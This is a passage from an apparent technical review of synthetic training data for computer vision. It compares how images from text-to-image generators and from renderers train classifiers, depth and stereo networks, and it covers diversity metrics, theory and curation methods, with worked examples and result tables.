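The decline is uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 3.5 Medium, both from 2024, beat all three generators from 2023. The study also used a guidance scale of 2 throughout, which may have put some generators at a disadvantage. Fan and colleagues had to search different ranges for different generators, from 1.5 to 10 for Stable Diffusion but only from 0.1 to 1 for Google's Muse. Still, the gap between 45.5% and 9.9% is large, and similar gaps appeared in other tasks. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained object detectors on images from five of the generators. A program drew the boxes around objects in both the real and the generated images. Average precision, which scores how well the predicted boxes match the reference boxes, was 20.2 after training on photographs, 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 with Qwen-Image. In segmentation, the mIoU scores for the same three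 training sets were 75.2, 49.3 and 12.6.

### Texture and fine detail

The researchers suspected that generated images have distorted textures and fine detail. To test this, they removed one kind of information from both the real and the generated images and retrained the classifiers. If the generated textures cause the gap to the photograph-trained network, the gap should shrink when texture is removed and grow when only texture is left.

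| What the classifier received | What this keeps | Gap between generated and real training images |
|---|---|---|
| Depth maps | Shape and layout | Smaller than with full images |
| Patches of 9 by 9 pixels | Local texture | Larger |
| Low frequencies only | Smooth colour and broad forms | Similar |
| High frequencies only | Fine edges and grain | Larger |

The researchers used an existing depth-estimation network to compute depth maps, which record how far each point is from the camera and so contain no colour or texture. For the texture test they used BagNet, which classifies images from small patches and cannot take in an object's overall shape. Both tests suggest that texture is the weaker part of generated images. Structure matters too, because generators whose full images trained better classifiers also did better in the depth test.

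Part of the damage comes from image compression. To save computation, Stable Diffusion and similar generators work on a compressed version of the image, then expand it with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed the ImageNet photographs through three such autoencoders, trained a classifier on the results and tested it on untouched photographs.

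| What the classifier received | No autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 73.0% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| Low frequencies only | 64.5% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| High frequencies only | 51.6% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 37.7% |

Autoencoder compression alone lowers accuracy by about 14 points when the classifier is given only high frequencies, but by only 2.5 points on full images. Those 2.5 points are a small part of the 27.5 lost with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Compression also cannot explain why newer generators do worse, because Flux's autoencoder does no more harm than the one from 2022.

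### Density and coverage

Convincing images can still make a poor training set if they all show the same few variants of a class. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposes two scores, density for realism and coverage for variety.

1. Convert N real and M generated images into feature vectors with a trained network.
2. Draw a sphere around each real image. Its radius is the distance to that image's k-th nearest real neighbour, so spheres are small where real images crowd together and large where they are sparse.
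3. Count which generated images fall into which spheres:

density = (1/kM) × Σⱼ (number of spheres that contain generated image j)

coverage = (number of spheres that contain at least one generated image) / N

If generated images had exactly the same distribution as real ones, density would average 1. Coverage would be about 1 − 1/2ᵏ when N and M are equal and large, or 97% for k = 5. This is because each close neighbour of a real image would be equally likely to be real or generated, and the sphere around that image contains no generated images only if its k nearest neighbours are all real. Density can exceed 1 when generated images are concentrated where real ones are most common.

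For example, suppose a single number describes each image, so the spheres are intervals, and let k = 2. There are eight real photographs of goldfish. Three are close-ups against a plain background, with values 1, 2 and 3. The other five show goldfish in settings such as ponds and plastic bags, with values 20, 24, 28, 32 and 36.

| Photograph | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 to 3 |
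| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 to 28 |
| 24 | 4 | 20 to 28 |
| 28 | 4 | 24 to 32 |
| 32 | 4 | 28 to 36 |
| 36 | 8 | 28 to 44 |

Generator A produces four close-ups, at 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.5. Each lies in three intervals, so density is 12/(2 × 4) = 1.5. Three of the eight photographs have a generated neighbour, so coverage is 37.5%. Generator B produces images at 2, 22, 27 and 34, which lie in 3, 2, 3 and 2 intervals. Its density is 10/8 = 1.25, and its coverage is 100%. Generator A scores higher for realism, but its images give a classifier no examples of a goldfish in a pond to train on.

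Many of the generators whose images trained poor classifiers resembled generator A, with high density and low coverage. Accuracy on photographs rose as coverage rose and density fell. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on both measures, which suggests that their images lie outside the range of real photographs. Coverage is probably more reliable than density, because *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as the sample grows, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues used 100,000 images.

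The prompts mattered a great deal. In a second version of the experiment, a language model described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and the generators used these descriptions as prompts instead of class names. Coverage rose, density fell and the classifiers improved, most of all for generators that had done badly with class names. Accuracy in the texture and high-frequency tests barely changed, so the captions improved the composition of the images but not their texture or fine detail.

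Among the thirteen generators, those with higher scores for matching the prompt trained worse classifiers when the prompt was a class name. One possible reason is that many newer generators, given only a class name, show the object clearly, in the centre, against a blurred or plain background. They add little variety of their own, so the prompt has to supply it. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that SDXL-Turbo and Flux-schnell produce surprisingly similar pictures when given the same prompt repeatedly.

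The reason newer generators produce less varied images is not settled. One possible cause is distillation, which trains a fast version of a generator to work in a few steps. The three pairs in the table differ mainly in this respect, and the fast version was worse each time: 10.3% against 30.5% for SDXL, 15.0% against 28.2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and 16.1% against 19.3% for Flux. Another possible cause is tuning for human taste. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) notes that over-optimising a generator for a reward, such as a predicted beauty score, often reduces diversity. Training generators on generated images could also contribute. In *MONET* (2026), researchers trained generators on mixtures of ImageNet photographs and generated images, and replacing a quarter of a fully generated set with photographs made the output much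 more diverse. None of these experiments shows how much each possible cause contributed to the decline across the thirteen generators.

### Conditions for synthetic training to work

Low coverage is also central to the theory. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, consider a classifier with two classes. Real images follow a distribution P and generated images a distribution Q. They assume that an image's correct label is the same under both, which is generous because it excludes generators that draw the wrong object for a label.

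In the favourable case, the generator can produce every kind of image that occurs in reality, and no kind is more than C times as common among real images as among generated ones. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, on generated images, between the true label probabilities and the classifier's predictions. The average divergence on real images is then at most C·D. The classifier's excess error, meaning its error above the best achievable, is at most the square root of twice the average divergence, so on real images it is at most √(2C·D). If C is 100, this bound is ten times as large as it would be if real and generated images had the same distribution, but more and better training on generated images still lowers it.

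In the unfavourable case, some real images are outside the range of what the generator can produce. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network can then be nearly perfect on generated images and as wrong as possible on those real ones. No amount of generated data reveals the problem, because a network that fails on those real images can behave identically on all generated images to one that succeeds. This holds even if the distributions of real and generated images are very close, since a flexible network can treat a photograph and a generated image differently when only a faint artefact separates them.

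Limiting how fast the network's output can change restores a guarantee about its error on photographs. Suppose the sign of a score f(x) decides the class of an image x, and the score can change by at most L per unit of distance. If the network labels a generated image x correctly, its label cannot flip within a distance |f(x)|/L of x. If the true labelling rule also changes slowly, every correctly labelled generated image has a zone around it where the network's label stays correct. The excess error on photographs is then at most the share of photographs outside all these zones.

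To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image generated images from all the captions. HunyuanImage 3.0 generated images from only 1,000 because of its cost. A trained classifier distinguished photographs from generated images almost perfectly. If it were perfect on all possible images, the two distributions could not overlap. The researchers then trained a network on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled photographs. Its error was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones, which would be impossible if the two distributions overlapped much.

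However, near-perfect separation shows "hardly any overlap" only between the images as exact arrays of pixels, and is weak evidence that their content differs. Any consistent trace is enough to tell the sets apart, and the autoencoder results show that compression leaves one in the high frequencies. The generated bears could cover the same poses and settings as the real ones and still carry such a trace.

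Ordinary training gave a milder result. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks from 14 families, including convolutional networks and transformers, on generated images alone. For each generator, networks with a lower error on generated images tended to have a lower error on photographs (r² up to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear relation). The researchers argue that if the sets of generated images and photographs do not overlap, the generated data cannot explain this correlation. The cause must then be inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a network and its training procedure to prefer some solutions over others. The argument is sound if the sets are separate, but it does not show which biases are responsible. The correlation is also useful only for comparing networks trained on images from the same generator. Across the thirteen generators in Adamkiewicz and colleagues' table, the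 three networks with the highest accuracy on generated images were the three worst on photographs. They were trained on images from SDXL-Turbo, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

### Why did SynCLR succeed?

SynCLR matched photograph-trained networks on several tests, but its setup differed from that of these experiments. It used 600 million images instead of 100,000, and 150 million captions instead of 200 class names. Its images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best of the thirteen generators when the prompt is a class name. The network learned to group images by caption instead of naming classes. The test was also easier, because SynCLR's linear probe learned from labelled photographs.

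The thirteen training sets had the same prompts, size and classifier, so the effect of the generator is well isolated. In *PolyGen*, Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues (2026) ran a second test with a different objective, training CLIP on 500,000 generated images and varying only where the images came from. Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave varied images that often strayed from the caption, while SDXL-Turbo and Sana gave accurate but similar ones. Using four generators instead of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone raised the average score over several tasks by 6.2%. The four included SDXL-Turbo, one of the worst sources in the classification study, so a narrow generator can still be useful as part of a mixture.

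The experiments also partly isolate the effect of caption variety. Detailed captions helped even when the generators and the number of images stayed the same. When the researchers used only 100 captions per class and generated five images from each, performance fell more for the generators that depended most on captions. But these captions described the real training photographs, so they also carried information about what real images contain. Adamkiewicz and colleagues call this a best case, since anyone who needs synthetic images usually lacks the photographs. SynCLR's captions came from a language model, so its success is stronger evidence that invented captions can supply variety.

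The best evidence on the training objective comes from Tian and colleagues' comparison on identical generated images, in which grouping by caption beat supervised training by 3.4 points in linear probing. Fan and colleagues found that CLIP training followed their power law up to about 64 million captions, while supervised training fell behind the power law at 4 million images. Their CLIP and supervised experiments also used different images and captions, so the objective was not the only change. No study here trained a network with SynCLR's objective on images from Flux or Qwen-Image.

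Scale is the least certain factor. In the theory, more images help if the generator produces some kinds of image too rarely, but not if it never produces them. The experiments with newer generators are too small to show which is the case. If Qwen-Image draws the same centred goldfish for every request, 600 million images generated from class names would probably add little, though the same number generated from SynCLR's captions might add a lot.

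### Attempts at repair

One approach leaves the generator alone and selects among its images. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, first divide the real images of each class into two groups. An image is "homogeneous" if it is the nearest neighbour of at least one other image in its class, and "heterogeneous" if it is not. Generated images resembled the homogeneous group more closely, which fits the picture of generators repeating typical examples. The method then scores generated images against each group separately:

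score = α × diversity + (1 − α) × fidelity

Fidelity measures how similar an image is to a real one, and diversity measures how far it lies from typical images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, networks reached 95% accuracy with 300,000 selected images, compared with about 500,000 random ones. The gains over random selection were smaller on ImageNet-1k, between 0.1 and 1.2 points, when researchers added the images to photographs or used them to fine-tune a trained network. The best value of α, the weight on diversity, rose with the size of the training set, so diversity mattered more once there were plenty of typical images.

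A common way to clean generated data is to keep the images that CLIP scores as closest to their label. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 to 9.3 points compared with random selection, apparently because CLIP also gives typical images higher scores. Liu and colleagues' method needs some real images as a reference, and it cannot supply variety that is missing from the generated images.

Mixing generators, as Brusini and colleagues did, addresses the cause of the problem directly. With four images per caption, one from each generator, the average score was 19.0% above the single-image baseline. Most of that gain came from having several images per caption, since four images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone raised the score by 14.1%. Using more generators improved image-text matching but not linear probing.

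Other methods make a single generator's images more varied. Harrington and colleagues adjust the random noise from which generation starts until a prompt's images differ from one another. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) instead steers the generator during sampling, and reports more diverse images from Qwen-Image and Sana with little change in how well they fit the prompt. Both results concern the images themselves, so it remains to be tested whether training on those images would raise a classifier's accuracy on photographs.

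Conditioning the generator on image features instead of words gave the largest improvement. In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) trained a diffusion model on the 130,000 photographs of ImageNet-100, conditioning it on each photograph's DINOv2 feature vector. They then generated new images from the same vectors with fresh noise and trained a ResNet-50 on only these images.

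| Training images for the ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.26% |
| Generated from class labels, best result | 68.5% |
| Generated from DINOv2 features, same number as real | 69.40% |
| Generated from DINOv2 features, four times as many | 79.26% |
| Real photographs with Mixup | 81.58% |
| Real photographs plus twice as many generated images | 82.22% |

A network trained on four times as many generated images beat one trained on the photographs by 2 points. Mixup, which blends pairs of training photographs and takes little compute, did better still without any generated images. The method also still depends heavily on photographs. The generator learned from the same photographs it was meant to replace, every generated image starts from the DINOv2 features of one of them, and DINOv2 had learned from 142 million more. These features give the generator the variety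 of the real set, which a class name does not.

*Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) conditions a generator on black-and-white masks showing the position of each microtubule (a thin filament inside cells), which it turns into realistic microscope images. Experts could not reliably tell these images from real recordings, and a segmentation network trained only on the generated images performed about as well on real images as one trained on real data. The mask fixes both the layout and the correct segmentation, and the range of scenes is much narrower than in ImageNet. The generator still lost diversity late in training, and the realism scores did not detect this, so the researchers also measured how similar the generated images were to one another.

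## Can rendered scenes replace photographs, and how realistic must they be?

A text prompt specifies only part of a generated image, so an Airbus may have the wrong engines, and images of goldfish may look much alike. A renderer instead starts from a full description of the scene. Whoever writes that description decides which objects appear, where they stand and how much they vary between images.

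### What a renderer computes

The scene description has four parts. Geometry gives the surfaces of every object, usually as a mesh of small triangles. Materials give each surface its colour, roughness and transparency. Lighting gives the position, strength and colour of each lamp. The virtual camera has a position, a direction and a field of view.

For each pixel, the engine follows a ray from the camera into the scene until it hits a surface. It then adds up the light that arrives at that point and leaves towards the camera:

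light towards camera = Σ (strength of incoming light × share the material sends towards the camera × cos θ)

The sum runs over all directions from which light arrives, and θ is the angle between the incoming light and the line perpendicular to the surface. Light from straight above a table has θ = 0 and counts in full. At θ = 60° the same beam spreads over twice the area, so it counts half as much. Some of the light comes from other surfaces, which is why a red wall tints a white cup beside it. Ray tracing estimates the sum by following random light paths, often thousands per pixel. Too few paths leave the image grainy, but more paths take more computing time.

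The same calculation supplies the labels. A point that lies X metres to the right of the camera's line of sight and Z metres ahead appears

u = f·X/Z

pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, a cup 0.5 metres to the right and 2 metres away appears 250 pixels from the centre. The engine needs Z to draw the cup, so it can save Z for every pixel as an exact depth map. It can also save the cup's outline, the direction in which each bit of surface faces, and the cup's position, distance and rotation, which are its spatial latents.

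*EfficientDepth* (2025) describes depth data from laser scanners and photo reconstruction as accurate enough to adapt a network to real images but generally sparse, with many pixels unmeasured.

*Beyond Flatland* (Gupta, O'Connell and Egger, 2021) proposed testing what the third dimension adds to training by rendering the same 3D objects with and without changes of viewpoint and lighting. Rendering suits this test because it can keep everything else the same. The paper describes the design but reports no results.

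### Depth estimation

Depth estimation is the task in which rendered images have done best. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, use them to repair the labels of real images:

1. They train a "teacher" network on rendered images only. It learns to estimate relative depth from a single image, meaning which points are nearer and by what proportion.
2. The teacher estimates depth for real images that come with noisy or incomplete measurements.
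3. A fitting procedure matches each estimate to the measurements and ignores measurements that are far off.
4. The final network trains on the repaired depth maps.

As a toy example of step 3, suppose the teacher gives four pixels relative depths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the sensor measured 2.5, 4.5 and 8.5 metres for the first, second and fourth. Doubling the teacher's values and adding 0.5 fits all three measurements. Applying the same formula to the third pixel converts its relative depth to 6.5 metres, which fills the gap in the sensor's data.

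The final network beat VGGT, the previous best model, by an average of 35.7% in locating the camera and 23.6% in the accuracy of the reconstructed scene. It also beat *Depth Anything V2* (2024) at estimating depth from a single image. Here exact labels on rendered images were more useful than imperfect labels on real ones. But the final network still trained on photographs, and its backbone, DINOv2, had already learned from others. *PXDepth* (2026) trains its depth model only on synthetic images with depth maps. *EfficientDepth* combines both kinds of data and warns that training on synthetic images alone may generalise poorly to real ones.

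Stereo matching provides a purer test. Two cameras side by side, a distance B apart, photograph the same scene, and a point at distance Z shifts between the two pictures by

d = f·B/Z

pixels. The network finds the shift d, called the disparity, for every pixel. Yan, Raistrick and Deng (2025), in *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?*, trained stereo networks from random weights on scenes built with Infinigen, so no earlier training on photographs could help. They then tested the networks on real image pairs without any fine-tuning.

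Yan and colleagues' final dataset has 163,396 image pairs. A network called DLNR, trained on it, was off by more than 2 pixels on 3.76% of pixels in Middlebury, a benchmark of indoor scenes. After training on a mixture of four older synthetic datasets with 600,000 pairs, the same network was off by that much on 5.21%. Yan and colleagues used Middlebury to choose their settings, so a fairer test is DrivingStereo, a set of road scenes they didn't use for tuning. The error there was 1.89%, compared with 2.74% for the mixture and 2.59% for the dataset used to train FoundationStereo, the leading stereo network at the time.

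All these rivals also learned from synthetic images, as do all state-of-the-art stereo methods, according to Yan and colleagues. The results therefore show that a network trained only on rendered images can work on real ones, but they do not measure how it would compare with a network trained on equally well-labelled photographs.

*SimpleProc* shows that rendered objects need little resemblance to real ones when training models to estimate depth from several views. Its program builds each object by sweeping a randomly shaped outline along a random curve, then covers it with brick, wave or noise patterns. It places the objects in front of eight cameras and sometimes encloses them in a box to represent a room. The table gives the share of pixels whose estimated depth is close enough to the true value on real benchmarks, after training on 8,000 images from each source.

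| Training images | KITTI (driving) | ScanNet (indoor) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleProc | 65.6% | 53.3% | 77.1% |
| Mixture of eight curated datasets | 55.7% | 56.8% | 73.2% |
| MegaSynth, which uses simple shapes with ready-made textures | 54.1% | 49.6% | 71.1% |

The curated mixture draws on game scenes, artists' 3D models and scans of real objects. At full size, 352,000 SimpleProc images reached 80.0%, against 81.8% for more than 692,000 curated ones. SimpleProc's shortfall came entirely from ScanNet, and without that benchmark it led by 86.6% to 86.3%. The researchers point out that ScanNet's reference depths are noisy and that many of its views hardly overlap. The network can match points between overlapping views, whether they belong to a sofa or an abstract blob. Without overlap, it has to rely on what rooms usually look like, which it cannot learn from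 abstract blobs.

### People, paintings and furniture

In Microsoft's *DAViD*, Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025) trained networks entirely on rendered images of people, then tested how well they estimated depth and surface direction and separated people from the background in real images. The dataset, released with the *DAViD* code, has about 300,000 images, split evenly between faces, upper bodies and whole bodies. Its labels include the fraction of each pixel that belongs to the person, which would be very hard to mark by hand around single strands of hair. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the networks have 0.3 billion parameters and perform as well as the much larger Sapiens-2B, with less than a sixteenth of the training compute of comparable approaches.

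One direct comparison of rendered scenes with photographs uses a museum task, in which a network has to match a visitor's phone photo of a painting to the museum's catalogue. The catalogue holds clean, frontal studio photographs, while visitors take theirs from one side, under gallery lights and sometimes through glass. In *SynGallery*, Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues (2026) put the catalogue photograph of each of 4,898 paintings on a virtual wall, randomised the lights, frame, wall colour and other details, and rendered the scene from five angles.

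They then trained the same network on different mixtures of catalogue photographs and renders, each totalling 12,403 images. Each trained version matched 148 real visitor photographs to the catalogue. The main score, GAP⁻, is a form of average precision that is higher when the network's most confident answers are correct.

| Training images | GAP⁻ | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 67.18 | 70.3% |
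| 60% photographs, 40% renders | 71.97 | 73.6% |
| 20% photographs, 80% renders | 72.77 | 74.3% |
| All renders | 73.47 | 75.0% |

The all-rendered set scored highest, and the score rose steadily with the share of renders. The lead was small, with 111 visitor photographs matched correctly against 104. Renders also helped in a larger test, which used 1,003 visitor photographs of all kinds of exhibits and more than 18,000 photographs of things outside the museum's collection, which the network should reject. Adding all 24,490 renders to the museum's full set of 397,121 catalogue photographs raised the score from 35.97 to 38.48. Training on the renders alone gave 34.38, less than the photographs alone, probably because the renders contained only paintings and so taught the network nothing about statues or furniture.

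SynGallery's training is only partly synthetic, because every render has a catalogue photograph on its virtual canvas and the network was pretrained on photographs. The result shows that a renderer can supply the angles and lighting missing from the museum's photographs.

Training on rendered images fell short on furniture in real rooms. *SUFLECA* (Ejaz, Fernandez Cortizas and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to fit a 3D model of an object, such as a chair, to the object in a photograph by finding its position, rotation and size. A fit counts as correct if it is within 20 centimetres, 20 degrees and 20% of the true values. For photographs whose objects already had matching 3D models, the researchers also rendered a copy with the models in about the same poses but random backgrounds and textures. The table shows the share of objects the network fitted correctly.

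| Training images | Number of images | Synthetic test rooms | Real test rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, renders and rendered copies | 557,000 | 48.7% | 42.6% |
| Photographs and renders, no rendered copies | 430,000 | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Synthetic images only | 422,000 | 50.9% | 40.6% |

Training on synthetic images alone gave the best results in the synthetic rooms and the worst in the real ones, which illustrates the domain gap. Ejaz and colleagues caution that some of the mixed set's advantage may come from its size. But the training sets in the second and third rows are nearly equal in size, and their results still differ by 1.7 points in real rooms, so size cannot explain most of this modest gap. ZeroCAD, an earlier method trained on 300,000 synthetic images of single objects, fitted only 30.1% of objects correctly in the real rooms, although its matching procedure was also different.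 A frozen, pre-trained encoder holds 86 million of SUFLECA's 101 million parameters, so the experiment does not show how well a model trained from scratch on rendered images would do.

All these tasks concern shape, distance or the identity of known objects. None of these studies covered classifying ImageNet photographs, which would require 3D models of a thousand kinds of thing in all their varieties.

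### Photorealism or domain randomisation?

There are two strategies for making networks trained on rendered images work on real ones. One is to make the rendered images as realistic as possible. The other, domain randomisation, gives objects random textures, colours and lighting, even if the result looks odd. If a wall is green in one image and purple in the next, its colour does not help predict the label, so training does not encourage the network to rely on it. Objects keep their shapes, so the network can still use shape to predict the label.

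Under Odunlami and colleagues' condition, the training set must cover every kind of real image. Randomisation is meant to include everything, but most of the images it produces show scenes that never occur. Photorealistic rendering concentrates on likely scenes, but leaves out whatever the designer forgets. It also keeps regularities that a task may need, such as the way polished metal reflects its surroundings.

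An early test of rendering quality, from 2016, concerned the direction in which a car is facing. The researchers rendered 91 detailed car models from 1,800 angles each and pasted the cars onto patches of real photographs. To measure the value of quality, they made three versions of the renders and added each to a set of real car photographs:

- simple materials under uniform light,
- complex materials, closer to real car paint, under uniform light,
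- complex materials under a lamp with random position, colour and strength.

The error in the estimated angle fell with complex materials and fell again with the random lamp. Simple renders raised the error once they outnumbered the photographs. The best version was both more realistic and more varied than the others, and its random lamp is a form of domain randomisation. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of realism and variety, though people have taken it as evidence for photorealism.

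In the same experiment, renders also helped by supplying angles that were rare in the photographs. These angles were rare because photographers prefer certain views of a car. On the ordinary test photographs, a network trained only on renders had a median error of 18 degrees, against 16 for one trained on photographs from the same collection as the test. On a sample with all angles equally common, the two networks had similar errors, 26.0 and 26.5 degrees. Adding 2,000 renders of the rarer angles to the training photographs cut the error to 16.0 degrees.

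Yan and colleagues tested realism in stereo matching more directly. They varied the number of light paths per pixel and tried cleaning grainy images with a denoising program. The table gives the percentage of wrong pixels on three real benchmarks.

| Rendering quality | Training pairs | Middlebury | ETH3D | KITTI 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 light paths | 5,000 | 6.09 | 3.69 | 10.69 |
| 1,024 light paths | 5,000 | 6.90 | 4.17 | 8.60 |
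| 1,024 light paths, denoised | 5,000 | 6.60 | 3.92 | 5.11 |
| 1,024 light paths, denoised | 30,000 | 5.63 | 2.91 | 5.45 |

With equal numbers of images, more light paths improved results on Middlebury and ETH3D. But rendering with less compute and building scenes faster together allowed six times as many images for the same total compute, and the larger set gave better results on both. On KITTI, which shows road scenes, the renders that took the most compute gave the worst results. Yan and colleagues suggest that grain in the training images prepares a network for KITTI's noisier photographs. This explanation fits the first two rows but not the third, because denoising removes grain yet gave a much lower error.

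Arranging furniture realistically had a similar effect. Infinigen normally takes about 51 minutes to arrange a room's furniture plausibly. A shortened version takes 13 minutes and produces a less orderly room. The full arrangement lowered the error on Middlebury from 6.60% to 6.15% but raised it on KITTI 2015 from 5.11% to 6.29%.

SynGallery shows that making rendered images imitate photographs can lower a network's score. Visitors' phone photographs contain blur, noise and compression artefacts, so Bartkowiak and colleagues added these defects to half of the training images at random. Compression lowered the score by 0.2 points, noise with reduced resolution by 1.7, motion blur by 2.9, and all of them together by 3.8. The researchers suggest that the defects destroyed the brushwork and small details that the network uses to tell paintings apart. The defects were meant to make the renders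 look more like the visitors' photographs, but they moved the renders further from those photographs in the features of DINOv3.

### Which properties of a scene matter most?

Earlier research concluded that "realism is overrated". Yan and colleagues qualify that conclusion by changing one property of their scenes at a time and training a new network on 5,000 image pairs for each setting. Their standard scene is a furnished room with 10 to 30 extra objects floating at random positions. The numbers are again percentages of wrong pixels. Booster is a benchmark with many shiny and transparent surfaces.

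| Change to the standard scenes | Middlebury | ETH3D | KITTI 2015 | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.60 | 3.92 | 5.11 | 10.60 |
| No floating objects | 12.52 | 4.47 | 6.19 | 16.40 |
| No furniture | 8.35 | 4.39 | 6.28 | 12.72 |
| Only chairs float | 5.29 | 3.64 | 7.02 | 11.22 |
| No materials on objects | 9.02 | 3.48 | 6.07 | 14.07 |
| Only metal and glass | 8.37 | 4.95 | 4.97 | 9.80 |
| Cameras 4 to 10 cm apart | 9.60 | 2.89 | 6.64 | 17.03 |
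| Cameras 20 to 30 cm apart | 7.01 | 14.05 | 5.37 | 8.96 |
| Realistic lighting only | 6.91 | 3.81 | 5.45 | 10.45 |

Removing the floating objects nearly doubled the error on Middlebury, even though they make the scenes less realistic. Removing the furniture, which makes the scenes more realistic, also raised the error on every benchmark. The best scenes therefore combined realistic rooms with floating objects. The lighting made so little difference that the effect could be chance.

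The distance between the cameras, which varied from 4 to 40 centimetres in the standard set, mattered as much as any other factor. For an object 2 metres away and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, cameras 4 centimetres apart give a shift of 20 pixels, and cameras 40 centimetres apart give a shift of 200. A network trained only on widely spaced cameras gets few examples of small shifts, which are typical of the ETH3D benchmark, and its error there more than tripled. The best objects and materials also depended on the benchmark. Chairs alone were best for the indoor scenes of Middlebury but worst for roads, and metal and glass helped on Booster but hurt on Middlebury. Some data therefore seems better partly because it matches a particular benchmark, and a wide mixture is safer when the target is unknown.

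SimpleProc includes a similar study of estimating depth from several views. Each row of this table compares two settings of one property by the average share of accurate pixels across the five real benchmarks.

| Property | Weaker setting | Stronger setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's field of view | Always narrow: 69.4% | Random: 75.9% | 6.5 |
| Number of large objects | One: 70.6% | Eight: 75.9% | 5.2 |
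| Shape of objects | Cubes, spheres and cylinders: 71.8% | Random curved surfaces: 76.8% | 5.0 |
| Surface colour | One colour per object: 73.8% | Combined random patterns: 75.8% | 1.9 |
| Fine relief on surfaces | None: 75.2% | Random bumps: 76.4% | 1.2 |
| Number of lamps | 5 to 10: 75.9% | 80: 76.7% | 0.8 |

The camera, the number of objects and their shapes each changed the result by at least 5 points, while colour, relief and lighting each changed it by less than 2. This ranking depends partly on how extreme the weaker settings were, since a camera that always has a narrow view is a severe restriction.

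Viewpoint again mattered most for recognising paintings. The SynGallery network scored 73.78 with all five angles and a completely fixed gallery, and randomising the textures, lights, glass, frames and camera position raised this only to 74.38. With frontal views alone it scored 68.55, barely above the photograph-trained network. However, the frontal set had only 4,898 images, compared with 24,490 in the full set, so the drop may partly reflect having fewer images. A set with three angles and 14,694 images scored 74.31, so the last two angles and nearly 10,000 extra images added almost nothing.

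Variation in geometry (viewpoint, camera spacing, and the number and shape of objects) thus mattered most in three different tasks. Appearance mattered most where the test depended on it, as with Booster's shiny surfaces. In all three tasks, the answer or the main difficulty lies in the geometry, so the same ranking may not hold for recognising object categories.

### Predicting whether a synthetic dataset will be useful

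Each of these findings required rendering a new dataset and training a new network. An easily computed score that predicted the outcome would save much of this work. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing scores can make that prediction. The study covers 21 versions of synthetic datasets in seven families, including industrial parts, driving scenes, aerial views of planes, crops and medical images of polyps. Some images are rendered and others generated. For each version, the researchers took a published measure of how well the data transfers between synthetic and real images.

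The researchers compared each real image with its synthetic counterpart or, where there was none, with the most similar of ten randomly chosen synthetic images. Appearance scores, such as the perceptual distance LPIPS, measure how alike two images look. Geometry scores use programs such as LoFTR and MASt3R to find matching points in the two images and count those consistent with a single change of camera position. The researchers then computed the correlation r between each score and the published results.

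| Score | All 21 versions | Without the industrial parts |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (appearance) | 0.585 | 0.271 |
| LoFTR (geometry) | 0.545 | 0.160 |
| MASt3R (geometry) | 0.531 | −0.022 |

No single score was reliable. Most of the correlation disappeared without one family, which supplied four of the 21 versions. Appearance scores tended to do better when the synthetic and real images differed in texture, weather or lighting, and geometry scores tended to do better when the images differed in viewpoint or arrangement.

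The researchers then combined a geometry score G from MASt3R with an appearance score A from DINOv3, after rescaling both so that 0 is the average:

score = a·G + b·A + c·G·A

Fitting a, b and c to the 21 results raised the correlation to 0.834. This estimate is optimistic because the researchers measured the correlation on the same 21 results, and because they chose the form of the equation as the best of sixteen they tried on the same data.

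The fitted formula also ranks a dataset that is poor in both geometry and appearance above one that is good in one and poor in the other, which is hard to defend as a general rule. The paper gives the points at which the score starts to rise with G and with A, and these imply weights in the proportions a = 0.62, b = 0.59 and c = 1. With these weights, a dataset one unit above average on both measures gets 2.2, and a dataset one unit above on one measure and one unit below on the other gets −1.0. A dataset one unit below average on both gets −0.2, which is higher than −1.0 because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

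Results were mixed on data not used for fitting. With ten versions for fitting and eleven for testing, the median correlation was 0.755. When the researchers used each family only for fitting or only for testing, the median ranged from 0.529 with two families for fitting to 0.841 with five. However, 19% of all such splits gave a negative correlation, and in those cases the score would have pointed to the wrong datasets.

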